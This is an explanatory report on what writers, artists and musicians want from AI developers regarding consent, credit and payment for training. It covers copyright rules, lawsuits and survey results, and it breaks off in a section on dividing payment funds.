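# What Writers, Artists and Musicians Want from AI Developers, and What Policy Assumes They Want

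## What is in dispute between creators and AI developers?

Generative AI systems produce text, pictures, music and video at a user's request. Companies train these systems by running a model, a very large set of adjustable numbers, over books, articles, drawings and recordings, and changing the numbers until the model predicts such material well. Much of the material is under copyright, and developers took a great deal of it from the web without asking its creators. Since 2022, when the image generator Stable Diffusion and the chatbot ChatGPT came out, creators have sued over this, and American actors and screenwriters have gone on strike partly because of AI.

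*Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 people who earn money from art and design, writing or programming, and groups the usual complaints under consent, credit and compensation. Monica Boṭa-Moisin coined the trio in 2017 for the cultural property of Indigenous peoples, and creators later used it in their objections to generative AI. Consent means that the creator agreed freely and knew what the agreement covered. Credit means explicitly acknowledging what the creator contributed to the model. Compensation can be money or some other return. The paper also puts complaints about copied styles and likenesses under credit, but a creator may object even to a clearly labelled imitation, so protection against imitation is better treated as a fourth demand.

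Developers reply that training needs no permission. In April 2025 the US courts combined a dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft before one judge in Manhattan. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports the two companies' argument that models "learn" from works and do not reproduce them. The publishers call the practice unlicensed copying that yields competing products. The sides also disagree about whether licensing is practical. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rightsholders, told the court that robust licensing markets for AI training already exist. The law professor Matthew Sag told the same court, in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), that licensing content at internet scale is impossible. Both could be right about different works, because a newspaper group can license millions of articles in one agreement,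 while licensing the work of a million illustrators would take a separate agreement with each of them.

### How a drawing gets into a model

Suppose an illustrator posts a drawing of a lighthouse on a personal website. A developer, or an organisation that assembles datasets for developers, uses software to download pages and images in bulk, including the drawing. General-purpose models often need billions of items, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The demand for consent applies at this stage because a later refusal achieves much less. The developer can delete the file, but has no dependable way to remove the drawing's influence from a finished model without training it again.

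Next the developer removes duplicates, filters out poor or explicit content and converts files to a standard format. Software cuts text into words or parts of words and represents each as a number. It may compress a picture into a set of key features, such as shapes and textures, and the model often trains on this compressed version. These operations involve copying, which copyright law restricts, so much of the legal argument is about this stage. None of them requires keeping the illustrator's name with the picture. If the developer keeps no record of names and sources, nobody can give credit afterwards, and the illustrator may never find out that the lighthouse picture was in the dataset. Creators therefore demand credit, or at least disclosure of what a developer used.

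The developer then trains the model. For one common type of image generator, this means adding visual noise to the lighthouse drawing in steps and having the model predict the noise. After each attempt, the software adjusts the model's numbers according to how closely the cleaned-up picture resembles the original. The model learns from captions which words go with which shapes, and by the end it can turn pure noise into a new picture on request. Language models learn in a similar way, by predicting missing or following words. Creators demand payment because training makes their work useful to the company. The amount is hard to set because, while a radio station can count how often it plays a song, there is no comparable measure of how much one drawing among billions of images contributed to a model.

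The last demand concerns what AI models produce. Kyi and colleagues distinguish a picture's content (the objects and concepts in it) from its style (how the artist expresses them), and generative AI can mimic both. Copyright protects the particular expression in a work, but anyone may use the work's facts, methods and concepts. An output that nearly duplicates the lighthouse may therefore infringe, while a new harbour scene in the same style probably does not. Creators who want limits on imitation are often asking for more than copyright gives them. The same is true of actors and singers worried about digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made copies of a real person's voice or appearance.

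Creators who keep their work out of a model's original training may still see it used in two later ways. First, once a model is public, other people can train it further on a small collection of works, and the UK government describes a technique, low-rank adaptation, that makes this fast and cheap. A stranger could adapt a model to one illustrator's portfolio even if the original developer had respected that illustrator's refusal. Second, many chatbots fetch material from the web when a user asks a question, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. A chatbot may therefore fetch and summarise an article that its writer kept out of training. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), which advises the EU's highest court on a Hungarian publisher's claim against Google, treats this retrieval separately from training.

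### Five rules, followed through one drawing

Under an opt-in, the developer may use the illustrator's drawing of a lighthouse only if the rightsholder has given permission. If the illustrator never answers the developer's email, the developer may not use the drawing.

Under an opt-out, the developer may instead use the lighthouse drawing unless the rightsholder has objected. The illustrator has to know about the rule and object in a form that the developer's software can recognise, such as an instruction to crawlers on the website. That instruction doesn't cover the copy that a customer posted elsewhere, and it may arrive after the developer has already collected the drawing.

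A text and data mining exception in copyright law lets people copy works for automated analysis without a licence. The EU's definition of text and data mining, which Szpunar sets out, covers every automated method of examining digital text and data to learn something from them, such as a pattern or a trend. Some exceptions let rightsholders opt out. Under the EU's general exception, a developer may mine an illustrator's drawing of a lighthouse unless the illustrator has objected in machine-readable form. Singapore's exception has no opt-out, so a developer with lawful access to the drawing may use it, for profit or not, and neither exception requires the developer to pay the illustrator.

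For a collective licence, the illustrator joins a collecting society, which licenses the works of many creators together. A developer buys one licence on common terms that covers the lighthouse illustration along with other works, and the society pays the illustrator a share of the fees under its rules. In a voluntary scheme, the illustrator can stay out. Creators who join give up some control because they generally cannot approve one developer and refuse another.

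Under a statutory licence, the law lets developers use a work in return for a set payment, and the illustrator cannot refuse. An Indian government department proposed such a licence in December 2025. As the UK government describes the plan, developers could train on any work they had lawful access to. They would pay a government agency, which would pass the money to collecting societies to distribute to rightsholders.

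These rules treat consent and payment separately. Under a statutory licence, creators are paid without being asked for permission. An opt-out lets them refuse but provides no payment to those who stay in, and even an opt-in guarantees only a chance to bargain. A creator's "yes" to a question about consent therefore doesn't show which of the five rules they would accept.

The United States has adopted none of the five as a general rule for training. A developer there who copied the lighthouse without asking can plead fair use, a defence that courts assess case by case. Judges weigh four factors:

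- the purpose of the use, including whether it is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the work
- the nature of the work, for instance how creative it is
- how much of the work the user took
- the effect on the market for the work

Most of the argument over AI concerns the first and the last.

### Who can say yes

All five rules depend on the rightsholder, who is often not the creator. Copyright usually begins with the author, but authors commonly transfer it to a publisher or producer to get published and paid. If the illustrator drew the lighthouse for a picture book and signed the copyright over, the publisher decides whether a developer may use it. The publisher may agree against the illustrator's wishes, or refuse a deal the illustrator would have liked. Any fee goes to the publisher first, and the illustrator's contract determines what share, if any, the illustrator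 receives.

Music rights are divided further. A pop song's music and lyrics may be by different people, and the producer and performers of each recording have separate protection. The music companies Universal Music Group, Concord and ABKCO sued the AI company Anthropic in 2023 over lyrics to songs featuring artists such as Beyoncé and the Rolling Stones, according to The News International's *Anthropic faces its next fair use test over song lyrics* (2026). Because the companies brought the case, it is evidence of what music publishers want, and the performers may or may not agree with them.

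The law treats credit separately from payment. In most countries authors have moral rights, which include the right to be named. In the UK, authors can waive these rights by contract but cannot sell them. US law gives creators no general enforceable right to attribution, as Kyi and colleagues note. An illustrator who has sold the copyright in a drawing may therefore still have a claim to be named in the UK, but in the US would have only what the contract provides.

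### What people say and what they choose

Evidence about what creators want comes from their stated and revealed preferences. Stated preferences are what they say they want in a survey, an interview or a government consultation, and revealed preferences are what their choices show when something is at stake.

Creators' survey answers can conflict with their choices even when they answer honestly. The illustrator might tell a survey that no company should ever train on the lighthouse, and a month later accept £500 to allow it. The illustrator gave up nothing by saying so in the survey, and may have meant the answer as a message to legislators. They may have accepted the money mainly to pay the rent, or because they believed developers already had the drawing. Some research provides evidence between these two kinds by examining what people would trade. Kyi and colleagues cite studies in which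 creative workers were willing to give up payment in return for attribution, which a survey asking about money and credit separately would have missed.

When creators don't opt out, it is hard to know why. Illustrators who never use an opt-out may be content for AI developers to train on their work, may never have heard of the opt-out, or may have looked at the form and decided that it would take a weekend and change nothing. A low number of objections is evidence of creators' wishes only if most of them knew they could object and could do so easily.

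### The law in December 2026

The law differs by country, and in the United States by case. Two federal judges in California ruled for developers in June 2025, on different grounds. William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) recounts, and Anthropic later settled the piracy claims. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on a record with no evidence of market harm, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), but warned that such copying will often be illegal. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) that ROSS had no fair use defence for training a legal search tool on a direct competitor's summaries. The tool only returned passages from existing judgments, so the ruling leaves open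 whether training generative AI is fair use. In the combined OpenAI cases the parties finished their written arguments in November, and the court has yet to schedule a hearing, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026). The EU permits text and data mining of lawfully accessed works for any purpose unless the rightsholder has opted out, but its Court of Justice has not yet ruled on whether this covers training generative models. On 3 November Szpunar advised the court to leave that question aside in the Google case, and offered only the provisional view that training does copy works and that the exception stays within the limits set by international treaties. The UK has no general exception, so a developer copying works there normally needs permission, apart from narrow exceptions for temporary copies and non-commercial research. UK law does not govern copying done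 abroad. Getty Images, a picture agency, lost a High Court claim against the developer Stability AI in 2025 and took it to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The UK government gave up its preference for an opt-out in March 2026, after a consultation, and by October had not set out what it would do instead. The chair of a parliamentary committee complained about this in the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), a letter to the minister for creative industries, and asked which minister was now in charge of the matter.

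## Do creators object to AI training itself?

Some creators would not let a developer train on their work under any terms. Others would agree on conditions, such as payment or a say in what the model is for. The rest don't mind, or are glad to have their work in a model. A licence can satisfy only the second group. Many surveys don't separate the first two groups, because both object to what developers have done so far. A novelist who would turn down every offer and one who would accept £1,000 both say "yes" when asked whether AI companies should need permission.

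### What British writers told ALCS

Britain's Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS) surveyed its members between June and August 2024 and received 13,574 replies. *A Brave New World?* (ALCS, 2024) gives the wording and the count for every question. About 38% of respondents called themselves authors and 31% academics, and 43% were 65 or older.

About 91% said they should be asked for permission if AI models train on their work, and 3% said they need not be. The 91% may have meant quite different things, as the two novelists did. Three later questions give a better idea of what writers would agree to.

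| What ALCS asked | Yes | No | "It depends" or "not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you want to be part of a scheme if ALCS secured payment for training? | 81% | 5% | 14% |
| Would you be happy to support a licence for prompts? | 54% | 10% | 36% |
| Would you be happy to support a licence for training? | 48% | 17% | 35% |

*AI Licences*, by the law firm Wiggin, explains the two licences. Under the prompt licence, an organisation could put a chapter of a book into an AI system and ask for the key points, but nobody could train the system on that chapter. The training licence would let a developer train a system on it.

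Support was 33 points lower for the training licence than for the paid scheme, although both concern training. When ALCS asked about the paid scheme, it told members to suppose that it had already obtained the money, in cases where writers could not realistically make individual deals. A writer who expects developers to train on their work anyway gives up nothing by saying yes to the scheme. The question about the training licence did not mention money, and ALCS had told members that it was too early to predict how large the fees would be, so a yes meant supporting permission for an unknown fee. One respondent drew this distinction between payment and permission, saying that payment for past training could only be "compensation for theft, not an implied retrospective licence".

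Of the people surveyed, 11,008 said yes to the paid scheme and 6,497 said yes to the training licence. So at least 4,511 people, a third of the sample, wanted a share of any payments but did not say yes to the licence.

Most of that fall seems to have little to do with training. Support had already dropped from 81% to 54% for the prompt licence, which involves no training, and it dropped only another six points for the training licence. This split is rough because the wording changed in several ways at once. But more people rejected the training licence outright (2,324, compared with 1,394 for the prompt licence), while the number who were unsure hardly changed. At least 930 people, or 7% of the sample, rejected the training licence without rejecting the prompt licence.

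A much smaller New Zealand survey, Copyright Licensing New Zealand's (CLNZ) *Writers & Publishers AI survey results* (2025), used similar questions and produced a similar pattern. It had 120 respondents, about a fifth of them publishers. Of all respondents, 55% would want payment for training if CLNZ could secure it, but only 33% favoured a prompt licence, and 30% favoured a training licence or a levy on AI output. The three-point gap between the two licences amounts to about four people, but the 22-point drop from payment to the prompt licence is harder to attribute to chance.

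Press reports of the British survey emphasised the higher figure. Publishers Weekly reported that authors were "not necessarily opposed" to training if they were asked for permission, paid and credited, and it cited the 81% but not the 48%. ALCS has an interest in licensing because it would collect the fees. In 2025 it agreed with two other British licensing bodies to develop a collective training licence, and its chief executive, Barbara Hayes, cited the survey as a reason, according to ALPSP's *PLS and ALCS agree to development of pioneering CLA generative AI licence*. Supporters of a training licence outnumbered opponents by nearly three to one, which gives the project some backing, but they were still a minority of respondents, and more than a third were undecided.

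Many of the undecided lacked basic information. About 77% of all respondents did not know whether anyone had trained a model on their work. In comments, members asked which works developers were using and what for. One asked whether the resulting AI would put other creative people out of work.

### How many refuse?

In late 2024, MIT Press, an American university publisher, asked about 6,000 of its authors whether, and on what conditions, they would support licensing their books for AI training. More than 850 replied in their own words, and Brand, Carrera and colleagues sorted the responses. Half of the respondents actively supported licensing or were open to it under certain conditions, and about 10% were ambivalent or undecided. Another 3% would let developers train on their books without consent, payment or attribution, and a further 3% would require only attribution.

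Brand and colleagues give no figure for outright refusal, but if their categories cover everyone and do not overlap, about 34% refused. Some of these replies were emphatic, including one that said "HELL NO". Not all of the 50% were enthusiastic. One author disagreed with the practice but thought it was inevitable, and so wanted payment and details of how the work would be used. Only about one author in seven replied, and people with strong feelings are the most likely to write a paragraph for their publisher, so the survey may overstate both refusal and support.

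In late 2023, the Authors Guild, which represents American writers, asked more than 2,400 authors whether they would license their work to an AI company if they could control whether the company used it in outputs and were paid extra for any substantial, identifiable use. Of these authors, 38% said they would, 33% said they would not, and 29% did not know. Earlier that year, 65% of the writers in the Guild's *AI survey 90 percent of writers believe authors should be compensated* had supported a collective licensing system. As in Britain, writers were more willing to support a general payment system than to license their own work.

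| Survey | Offer | Agreed | Refused | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCS, 2024 | Collective training licence, no fee named | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| Brand and colleagues, 2024 | Licensing on terms the author proposed | 56% | about 34% | about 10% |
| Authors Guild, 2023 | Licence with control over outputs and extra payment | 38% | 33% | 29% |
| CLNZ, 2024–25 | Training licence or levy on output | 30% | 34% | 36% |

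Refusal rates differ between the surveys partly because the share of undecided respondents differs. Among people who gave a definite answer, the share refusing was 26% in the ALCS survey, 38% at MIT Press, 46% at the Authors Guild and 53% in New Zealand. The ALCS sample also leans towards people with less to lose. Concern about training was 57% among its members aged 75 or over and 51% among those who had stopped writing, compared with 75% to 78% among those aged 25 to 64.

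Some writers who refused one offer might accept a better one, while some of the undecided would end up refusing. Allowing for both, perhaps a sixth to a third of writers would refuse on any terms, and somewhere between two-fifths and a half would agree under certain conditions. All four samples were self-selected, so these ranges are rough, and they may not hold for illustrators, musicians or actors.

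Few creators support AI training unconditionally. Only 3% of the Authors Guild's respondents thought it acceptable for AI companies to use their books without consent or payment, close to the 3% to 6% at MIT Press. Indifference is slightly more common, with 8% of ALCS respondents (1,152 writers) not concerned about training on their work. Only 516 people in the whole survey did not want payment if they went uncredited, so at least 636 of the unconcerned writers, more than half, did.

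One much-quoted figure seems to contradict these findings. Between February and May 2025, Clementine Collett, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, surveyed 258 published novelists in the UK and 74 literary agents and publishing staff. The university's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work entirely* (2025) reports that 93% of the novelists would "probably" or "definitely" opt out under the opt-out rule that the UK government then preferred. If read as a measure of refusal, that is about three times the highest estimate above.

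The 93% opt-out figure makes more sense as a response to the rule on offer, under which novelists who stayed in would have earned nothing. Even those who would gladly sell a licence had every reason to opt out first and negotiate afterwards, so the 93% must include many who would sell on the right terms. Of the same novelists, 48% wanted an industry body, such as a writers' union or society, to handle AI licensing, so at least 41% must have given both answers. However, choosing who should run the licensing does not commit anyone to selling.

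The survey also found that about 86% of all respondents, including agents and publishers, preferred an opt-in rule with payment. This doesn't show how many would allow training, because a writer who intends to refuse every request has as much reason to prefer that rule as one who hopes to be paid.

### Conditions that change the answer

The largest measured shift in refusals comes from control over what the model produces. When the Authors Guild removed that control from its offer, so that the company could not block prompts asking for an imitation or prevent significant use of the work in outputs, the share refusing rose from 33% to 78%. More than half of the people who refuse the weaker deal therefore don't oppose training under all terms, since they either accept the stronger deal or are unsure about it.

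Interviews can explain more about such conditions than tick-box questions can. *Creative Writers’ Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models* (Gero, Desai and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews of about an hour each with 33 novelists, poets, essayists, journalists and fan fiction writers in the United States and Canada. The researchers chose participants to cover a range of genres, careers and attitudes to AI, so the study can show what reasons writers give but not how common each reason is.

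Gero and colleagues added a question about whether the organisation training the model was commercial, non-profit or academic, because early interviewees cared so much about it. Many writers wanted payment from companies that could afford it and were more relaxed about non-profits. Writers who earned most of their income from writing were more likely to expect payment whether or not the developer made money. A romance novelist in this group said that writing was a job, and that they had a house to pay for and children to clothe. Some of the MIT Press authors thought it might be better to license models under public control, because technology companies already earn billions from publicly funded research.

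Purpose also mattered because writers often could not tell what they would be contributing to. One poet in the interviews said that knowing the end result, and why the developer wanted the poems, would make opting in much more attractive. Another compared contributing to having work in an exhibition, where an artist would expect to know the theme. Developers of general-purpose chatbots would find it harder to explain the purpose of a poet's contribution than developers of a medical search tool, because they can hardly predict what millions of people will ask the chatbot to write.

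The same writer can give different answers for different works. One poet and translator would hold back newer pieces until they had earned what they could, and would worry less about them afterwards. Others worried less about their early work because they had since become better writers. But older work can still cause concern. One writer feared that essays from different stages of their gender transition could be used against their community through a model, because readers would no longer see when each had been written. The same writer found it haunting that a colleague's words about an attacker, from a non-fiction book that included accounts of an assault, were now in a model. A romance novelist was most disturbed by the use of prize-winning non-fiction that had taken decades of research.

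These cases make it hard to assign each creator to a single position. A poet may refuse to allow AI training on this year's collection, sell training rights to the last one, and allow training on a student notebook for free. A survey question about "your work" requires one answer for all three, and some respondents who tick "it depends" or "not sure" are probably in this situation.

The perceived threat of competition from AI varies by genre. In the Cambridge survey, 66% of all respondents thought romance authors were "extremely threatened" by AI, and about 60% said the same of thriller and crime writers. Collett's *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (2025) adds that respondents considered literary fiction the least at risk. Neither source breaks down willingness to license by genre, so it is unclear whether romance writers refuse more often.

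In the ALCS survey, 82% of scriptwriters and journalists were concerned about training, compared with 74% of authors and 68% of academics. Competition from AI could explain the differences. A scriptwriter told ALCS that if AI learned from their scripts, "I could be doing myself out of a job". Academics usually live on a salary and can gain when other people take up their ideas. One MIT Press author welcomed training as a way of getting ideas into "the intellectual landscape". However, age may account for some of the differences, and ALCS does not separate the effects of age and profession.

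### Refusal that payment would not change

*I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (Taylor, Mire and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 15 queer artists in the United States, including visual artists and craftspeople. The interviews took place from March to May 2024. The researchers invited people with positive or negative attitudes to AI. Nine of the 15 disliked generative AI, four were neutral and two liked it. Taylor and colleagues do not claim that the group represents queer artists in general.

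Only one of the 15 creators lived mainly from art, so fear for their own income explains little of the hostility. Several made art mainly to give away or share with a community, and they objected to developers taking it without having any such relationship with them. Most worried about other artists' jobs, though they had no art jobs of their own to lose. Paying them a fee would do little to address that worry. One fan artist felt guilty about having used a chatbot even once and described it as close to a betrayal of other writers and artists.

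Distrust of developers was also an obstacle. An artist who works in textiles, ceramics and printmaking feared that a company might collect photographs from a forgotten blog, and doubted that developers would respect an opt-out. The artist now shares work only in person. Better terms would not persuade someone who doubts that the developer will keep to them, though proof of compliance might.

Consent did matter to some of the others. Fan artists condemn "tracing", copying another person's drawing without permission, but accept the use of templates that an artist has published for others to use. One artist applied the same distinction to AI and considered a model trained on a consensual dataset more ethical. Another agreed that asking permission would help a lot, but still worried that people would use the model to make images degrading to others. Permission to train would have to come with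 limits on use for her. Some of the artists also judged private or non-profit use of AI much less harshly than use for profit.

Financial insecurity may strengthen opposition to generative AI. *Precarity and Solidarity* (Lamb, Brown and Grossman, 2024) surveyed 137 people who had ever earned money from fiction. The lead author, who is openly queer and disabled, recruited through writers' online networks, so more than 60% of respondents were queer and a similar share were disabled. The 54 who were both had a median writing income of about $700, against $3,000 for a comparison group of 75 other writers. Of the 54, 72% rated generative AI's effects on the fiction industry as very negative, against 52% of the comparison group. These ratings don't measure willingness to license work for training, but in the written answers that the researchers analysed, queer and disabled writers also called the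 technology unethical because developers had trained it on copyrighted work without authorisation.

Some creators refuse for reasons that no contract with them could address. MIT Press authors mentioned the water and energy that AI consumes, the errors it produces, and the ethical approvals under which they had gathered their research. Several ALCS members said they did not want to accept money for something they thought wrong. One valued the right to refuse above payment, and another would not take a fee because it might encourage the use of original writing. A statutory licence would take away the choice to refuse, which matters most to these writers.

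### Writers who use AI or welcome training

Some writers want their work in the training data. A professional novelist who had never used a language model told Gero and colleagues that influencing how such a machine thinks was "incredible" and might be "my place in history". Others spoke of nourishing the technology with literary writing. Two writers from under-represented racial groups were keen to contribute because they wanted the models to be more diverse. A Black writer and scholar disagreed, fearing that models would blend Black writing into a supposedly universal art that mainly served white people in power.

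Many more creators use AI than welcome unpaid training. In 2024 only 9% of ALCS members had knowingly used AI in their writing. One was a romance author who plans, drafts and edits with AI and publishes a novel a month to support a family. A third of the British novelists in the 2025 survey used it, mostly for tasks they considered non-creative, such as looking up information. Many of Collett's respondents accepted that AI could help with such tasks but wanted tools trained on licensed data. A freelance writer in the American interviews, self-described as "very pro AI", also insisted that the people who produce the content be paid.

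Writers' organisations do not necessarily object when authors train a model on their own books. Mary Rasenberger, head of the Authors Guild, told Michigan Public (2024) that using AI to make derivative works from one's own writing was "completely acceptable". Her reservation was that the general-purpose models underlying such experiments may contain other people's work.

Writers who use AI object to training less than those who don't, but most still object. Publishers Weekly's *New report examines writers attitudes toward AI* (2025) describes a survey from that summer in which almost all non-users and 61% of advanced users were concerned about tools trained on copyrighted text. The two groups are even further apart on AI in general. Holloway's *News Summary* reports a survey of the writing profession by Gotham Ghostwriters and Bernoff.com, in which 92% of users said AI made them more productive,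 while only 3% of non-users considered it a positive force for the profession.

Objections to training will not necessarily fade as more writers take up AI. Using the tools may soften people's views, but writers who object to training may also avoid the tools for that reason. An illustrator in the study by Taylor and colleagues had deliberately never used generative AI because developers built it from people's work without consent. Unlike a single survey, surveys that follow the same writers over several years could separate the two explanations.

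The licensing figures are also getting old, because writers gave all the responses before the Californian rulings of June 2025 and the Anthropic settlement. Those events could have shifted opinion either way, by making resistance look futile or by showing that developers can be made to pay. In 2026, Holloway was inviting writers to respond to a second edition of the Gotham Ghostwriters survey. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) co-published the novelist survey and still relied on its 2025 findings in a review of British policy written shortly before the government's 2026 assessments.

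## What payment do creators think fair?

Many of the creators who would allow AI training want payment for it, and in several large surveys about nine in ten respondents say that developers should pay. Creators agree on little beyond that. "Compensation" could mean a one-off £50, a yearly share of a company's revenue or a government fund for the arts, and creators who want one of these may reject the others. They also disagree about whether the money should go to the copyright holder or to the person who made the work.

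### Agreement on the principle

In a 2023 survey of more than 1,700 writers, 90% wanted compensation for AI training and 65% supported a collective licence. At least a quarter therefore wanted payment but did not endorse the licence. Overall, 27% of respondents were unsure about the licence and only 9% opposed it. The Authors Guild notes that many of the opponents did not want AI to use their work at all.

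The largest survey of musicians appears in *AI and Music*, a study by the consultancy Goldmedia for GEMA and SACEM, the German and French music collecting societies. In late 2023, 15,073 of their roughly 290,000 members replied. About 90% agreed that copyright holders "must benefit financially" when AI systems use their works as input, including 79% who agreed fully. A version for Australia and New Zealand, Goldmedia's *AI and Music* (2024), drew 4,274 replies from the more than 119,000 members of APRA AMCOS, the local collecting society. In that survey, 93% of respondents wanted copyright holders to be involved commercially, for instance through a licence.

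People join a collecting society to get paid for their music, so members probably favour payment more than other musicians do. Only 5% of members replied in Europe and under 4% in Australasia. The question was also broad. Goldmedia describes several ways to pay: a charge when a developer trains a model, a share of the net revenue from the finished product, a payment scheme set by law, and compensation for past copying. A musician who wants any one of these would agree that copyright holders must benefit.

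Musicians may also want payment both for the use of their recordings and compositions in training and for the work they later lose to AI. Of the German and French respondents, 71% feared that AI could stop music creators making a living. Goldmedia estimated that AI would put 27% of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028, or about €950 million in that year. The estimate relies on expert interviews and the societies' own data, and the societies have an interest in a high figure. Still, the two losses call for different payments. A composer of background music for television, for example, may lose most commissions to AI even if developers trained on only a few of the composer's tracks, and payment for training would replace little of that income. Besides payment, GEMA says that developers should not use trained systems to generate music that competes directly with human work.

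In October 2026, the International Federation of Reproduction Rights Organisations (IFRRO), an umbrella body for collecting societies, published the newest survey, which covers text and images. *IFRRO Releases New Study on AI, Copyright Issues* (Albanese, 2026) reports that more than 90% of nearly 2,000 respondents agreed that generative AI had directly harmed rightsholders' earnings, and 96% thought that copyright law did not protect them adequately. A much smaller share, though still more than half, believed that AI-specific licences would "greatly improve" their economic situation, even though respondents who blame AI for lost income have reason to welcome a remedy. Some of those who did not expect a great improvement may still expect licences to help a little.

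Another reason to be cautious about IFRRO's figures is who answered the survey. Collecting societies passed it on to their members, and one invitation, Copyright Agency's *Call for responses to short survey on market impact of generative AI* (2026), went out on 3 July with a deadline five days later. People who respond at such short notice probably care about the subject more than most. IFRRO's member societies also represent publishers as well as authors and visual artists, according to its *AI Governance Guide* (2026), and the headline figures do not separate these groups. An illustrator and a publisher could both want licences but expect very different shares of the fee.

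### What artists chose from a list

In *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (2024), Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues asked artists what type of compensation they would consider fair if someone used their artwork to train an AI art model. The question had 13 options, including several that involved no payment. The researchers recruited people between March and September 2023, at first through social media, flyers and emails to artists' groups, and later through a panel run by the survey company Qualtrics. Of the 516 participants, 459 completed the survey.

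*When Algorithms Meet Artists* (Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein, 2025) later reused the data to compare artists' opinions with public discussion of AI art. It kept only the 252 respondents who were practising artists living in the United States. The original survey's first round of recruitment also brought in 252 people, but they were a different group. Because the smaller sample is part of the larger one, the similar results don't confirm each other.

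| What would be fair | All artists (465 answers from 459 people) | US practising artists (252 people) |
|---|---|---|
| No payment needed, but for-profit companies should not profit | 22.8% | 22.2% |
| Would donate the work | 17.6% | 19.8% |
| Flat fee | 11.8% | 8.7% |
| Share of the model maker's profit | 11.0% | 10.7% |
| Share of any profit | 6.9% | 7.9% |
| Share of profit from works made with the model | 6.9% | 6.7% |
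| No payment needed, but nobody else should profit | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| No payment needed | 4.7% | 5.2% |
| New tax on those who profit | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Not comfortable with any option | 9.0% | 9.9% |
| Other | 2.2% | 3.2% |

Lovato and colleagues report that half of the respondents did not need compensation. More than half of them, however, objected to someone else profiting, so they were not offering free training data to commercial developers. Across the full sample, about 38% objected to a company profiting or rejected every option, another 38% wanted some form of payment or a tax, and 22% would donate their work or did not need to profit. A non-profit developer would face less resistance, since respondents who chose the most popular answer objected only to for-profit companies.

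The artists said what they would consider fair, but they might accept something else. Some who objected to companies profiting might still take a share if they thought the profits were inevitable, as many writers in the ALCS survey seemed ready to do.

About half of these artists said they needed no money, while nine in ten musicians wanted copyright holders to be paid. The wording of the questions explains part of the difference. The musicians judged a general principle, and someone who would give away their own song can still think that developers should pay songwriters. The samples also differ. Only 44% of the artists called themselves professionals, while GEMA and SACEM members already have an arrangement for collecting royalties. Gero and colleagues found that writers who earned their living mainly from writing were more likely to expect payment, and the same may be true of artists.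 About a third of the artists were painters and only nine people gave illustration as their practice, so the survey provides little evidence about commercial illustrators, who have more commissions to lose.

The odds of calling AI art models a positive development were about 15 times higher among artists who would donate their work than among those who would not. Yet the most common set of opinions, held by 18 of the 252 US artists, included both a willingness to donate and the belief that AI threatened art workers. These 18 also wanted developers to disclose their training data and thought that AI pictures in an artist's style should belong to that artist.

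### Four ways to calculate a payment

**A flat fee** is a set sum for each work or each period of use. The publisher HarperCollins offered some of its authors such a deal in 2024. The creator knows the amount in advance. An illustrator paid £50 for the lighthouse drawing keeps the money even if the AI product fails, but gets nothing extra if it succeeds. Lovato and colleagues also asked artists about a flat fee for each derivative work sold, which they would receive for as long as people bought the pictures. The results group all flat fees together, so they don't show how many artists preferred the recurring kind.

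**A revenue share** gives creators a percentage of what the developer earns. In GEMA's statement about the survey, its chief executive, Tobias Holzmüller, called for "a fair share of the revenues". The artists in the American survey instead chose between shares of profit, which can be very different. If a developer takes in £2 billion in a year and spends £2.1 billion, a 5% share of revenue would give creators £100 million, while a 5% share of profit would give them nothing. The developer could also stay unprofitable for years by choosing to spend more on computing. Creators who want a profit share would need to agree with the developer on what counts as a cost.

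**A levy** is a charge that the law places on AI companies or their products. The money goes into a fund, which may pay creators individually or support culture in general. As under a statutory licence, creators usually cannot refuse the use of their work. In the survey by Lovato and colleagues, the tax option drew only six answers. The researchers did not tell respondents that artists would receive the money, and a follow-up question asked what the tax should support. A levy that guaranteed payments to artists might have drawn more support.

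**Payment by measured influence** would divide the money according to how much each work affected the model. One way to measure this is to train the model with and without the work and compare the results. This is far too expensive to repeat for billions of works, and it gives odd results when works resemble each other. Suppose two illustrators have drawn the same lighthouse equally well, and a model's ability to draw it is worth £100. Removing either drawing changes nothing because the other remains, so each illustrator would get £0, even though the model couldn't draw the lighthouse without at least one of their drawings.

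A method from game theory, the Shapley value, avoids this result. It adds the works to the dataset in every possible order and averages the value that each one adds. The first lighthouse drawing added contributes £100 and the second contributes nothing. Each drawing comes first in half of the orders, so its value is (£100 + £0) ÷ 2 = £50. Just 20 works can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways, so anyone using the method on a real dataset would have to estimate the values from a small sample of orders. Creators would have to trust an estimate that they could not check. Payment by influence would also favour artists with unusual styles over those whose work resembles much else in the dataset. Lovato and colleagues did not include payment by influence among their options, so their survey does not show whether artists would consider it fair.

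### How a fixed fund shrinks

Levies and revenue shares both produce a fund that someone must divide. If the fund contains F pounds, administration takes a fraction a, and N works qualify for equal payments, each work earns F × (1 − a) ÷ N. With £100 million a year in the fund and no administration costs, an illustrator with 200 qualifying pictures would receive the following.

| Works that qualify | Payment per work | Illustrator with 200 pictures |
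|---|---|---|
| 1 million | £100 | £20,000 |
| 10 million | £10 | £2,000 |
| 100 million | £1 | £200 |
| 1 billion | 10p | £20 |
| 5 billion | 2p | £4 |

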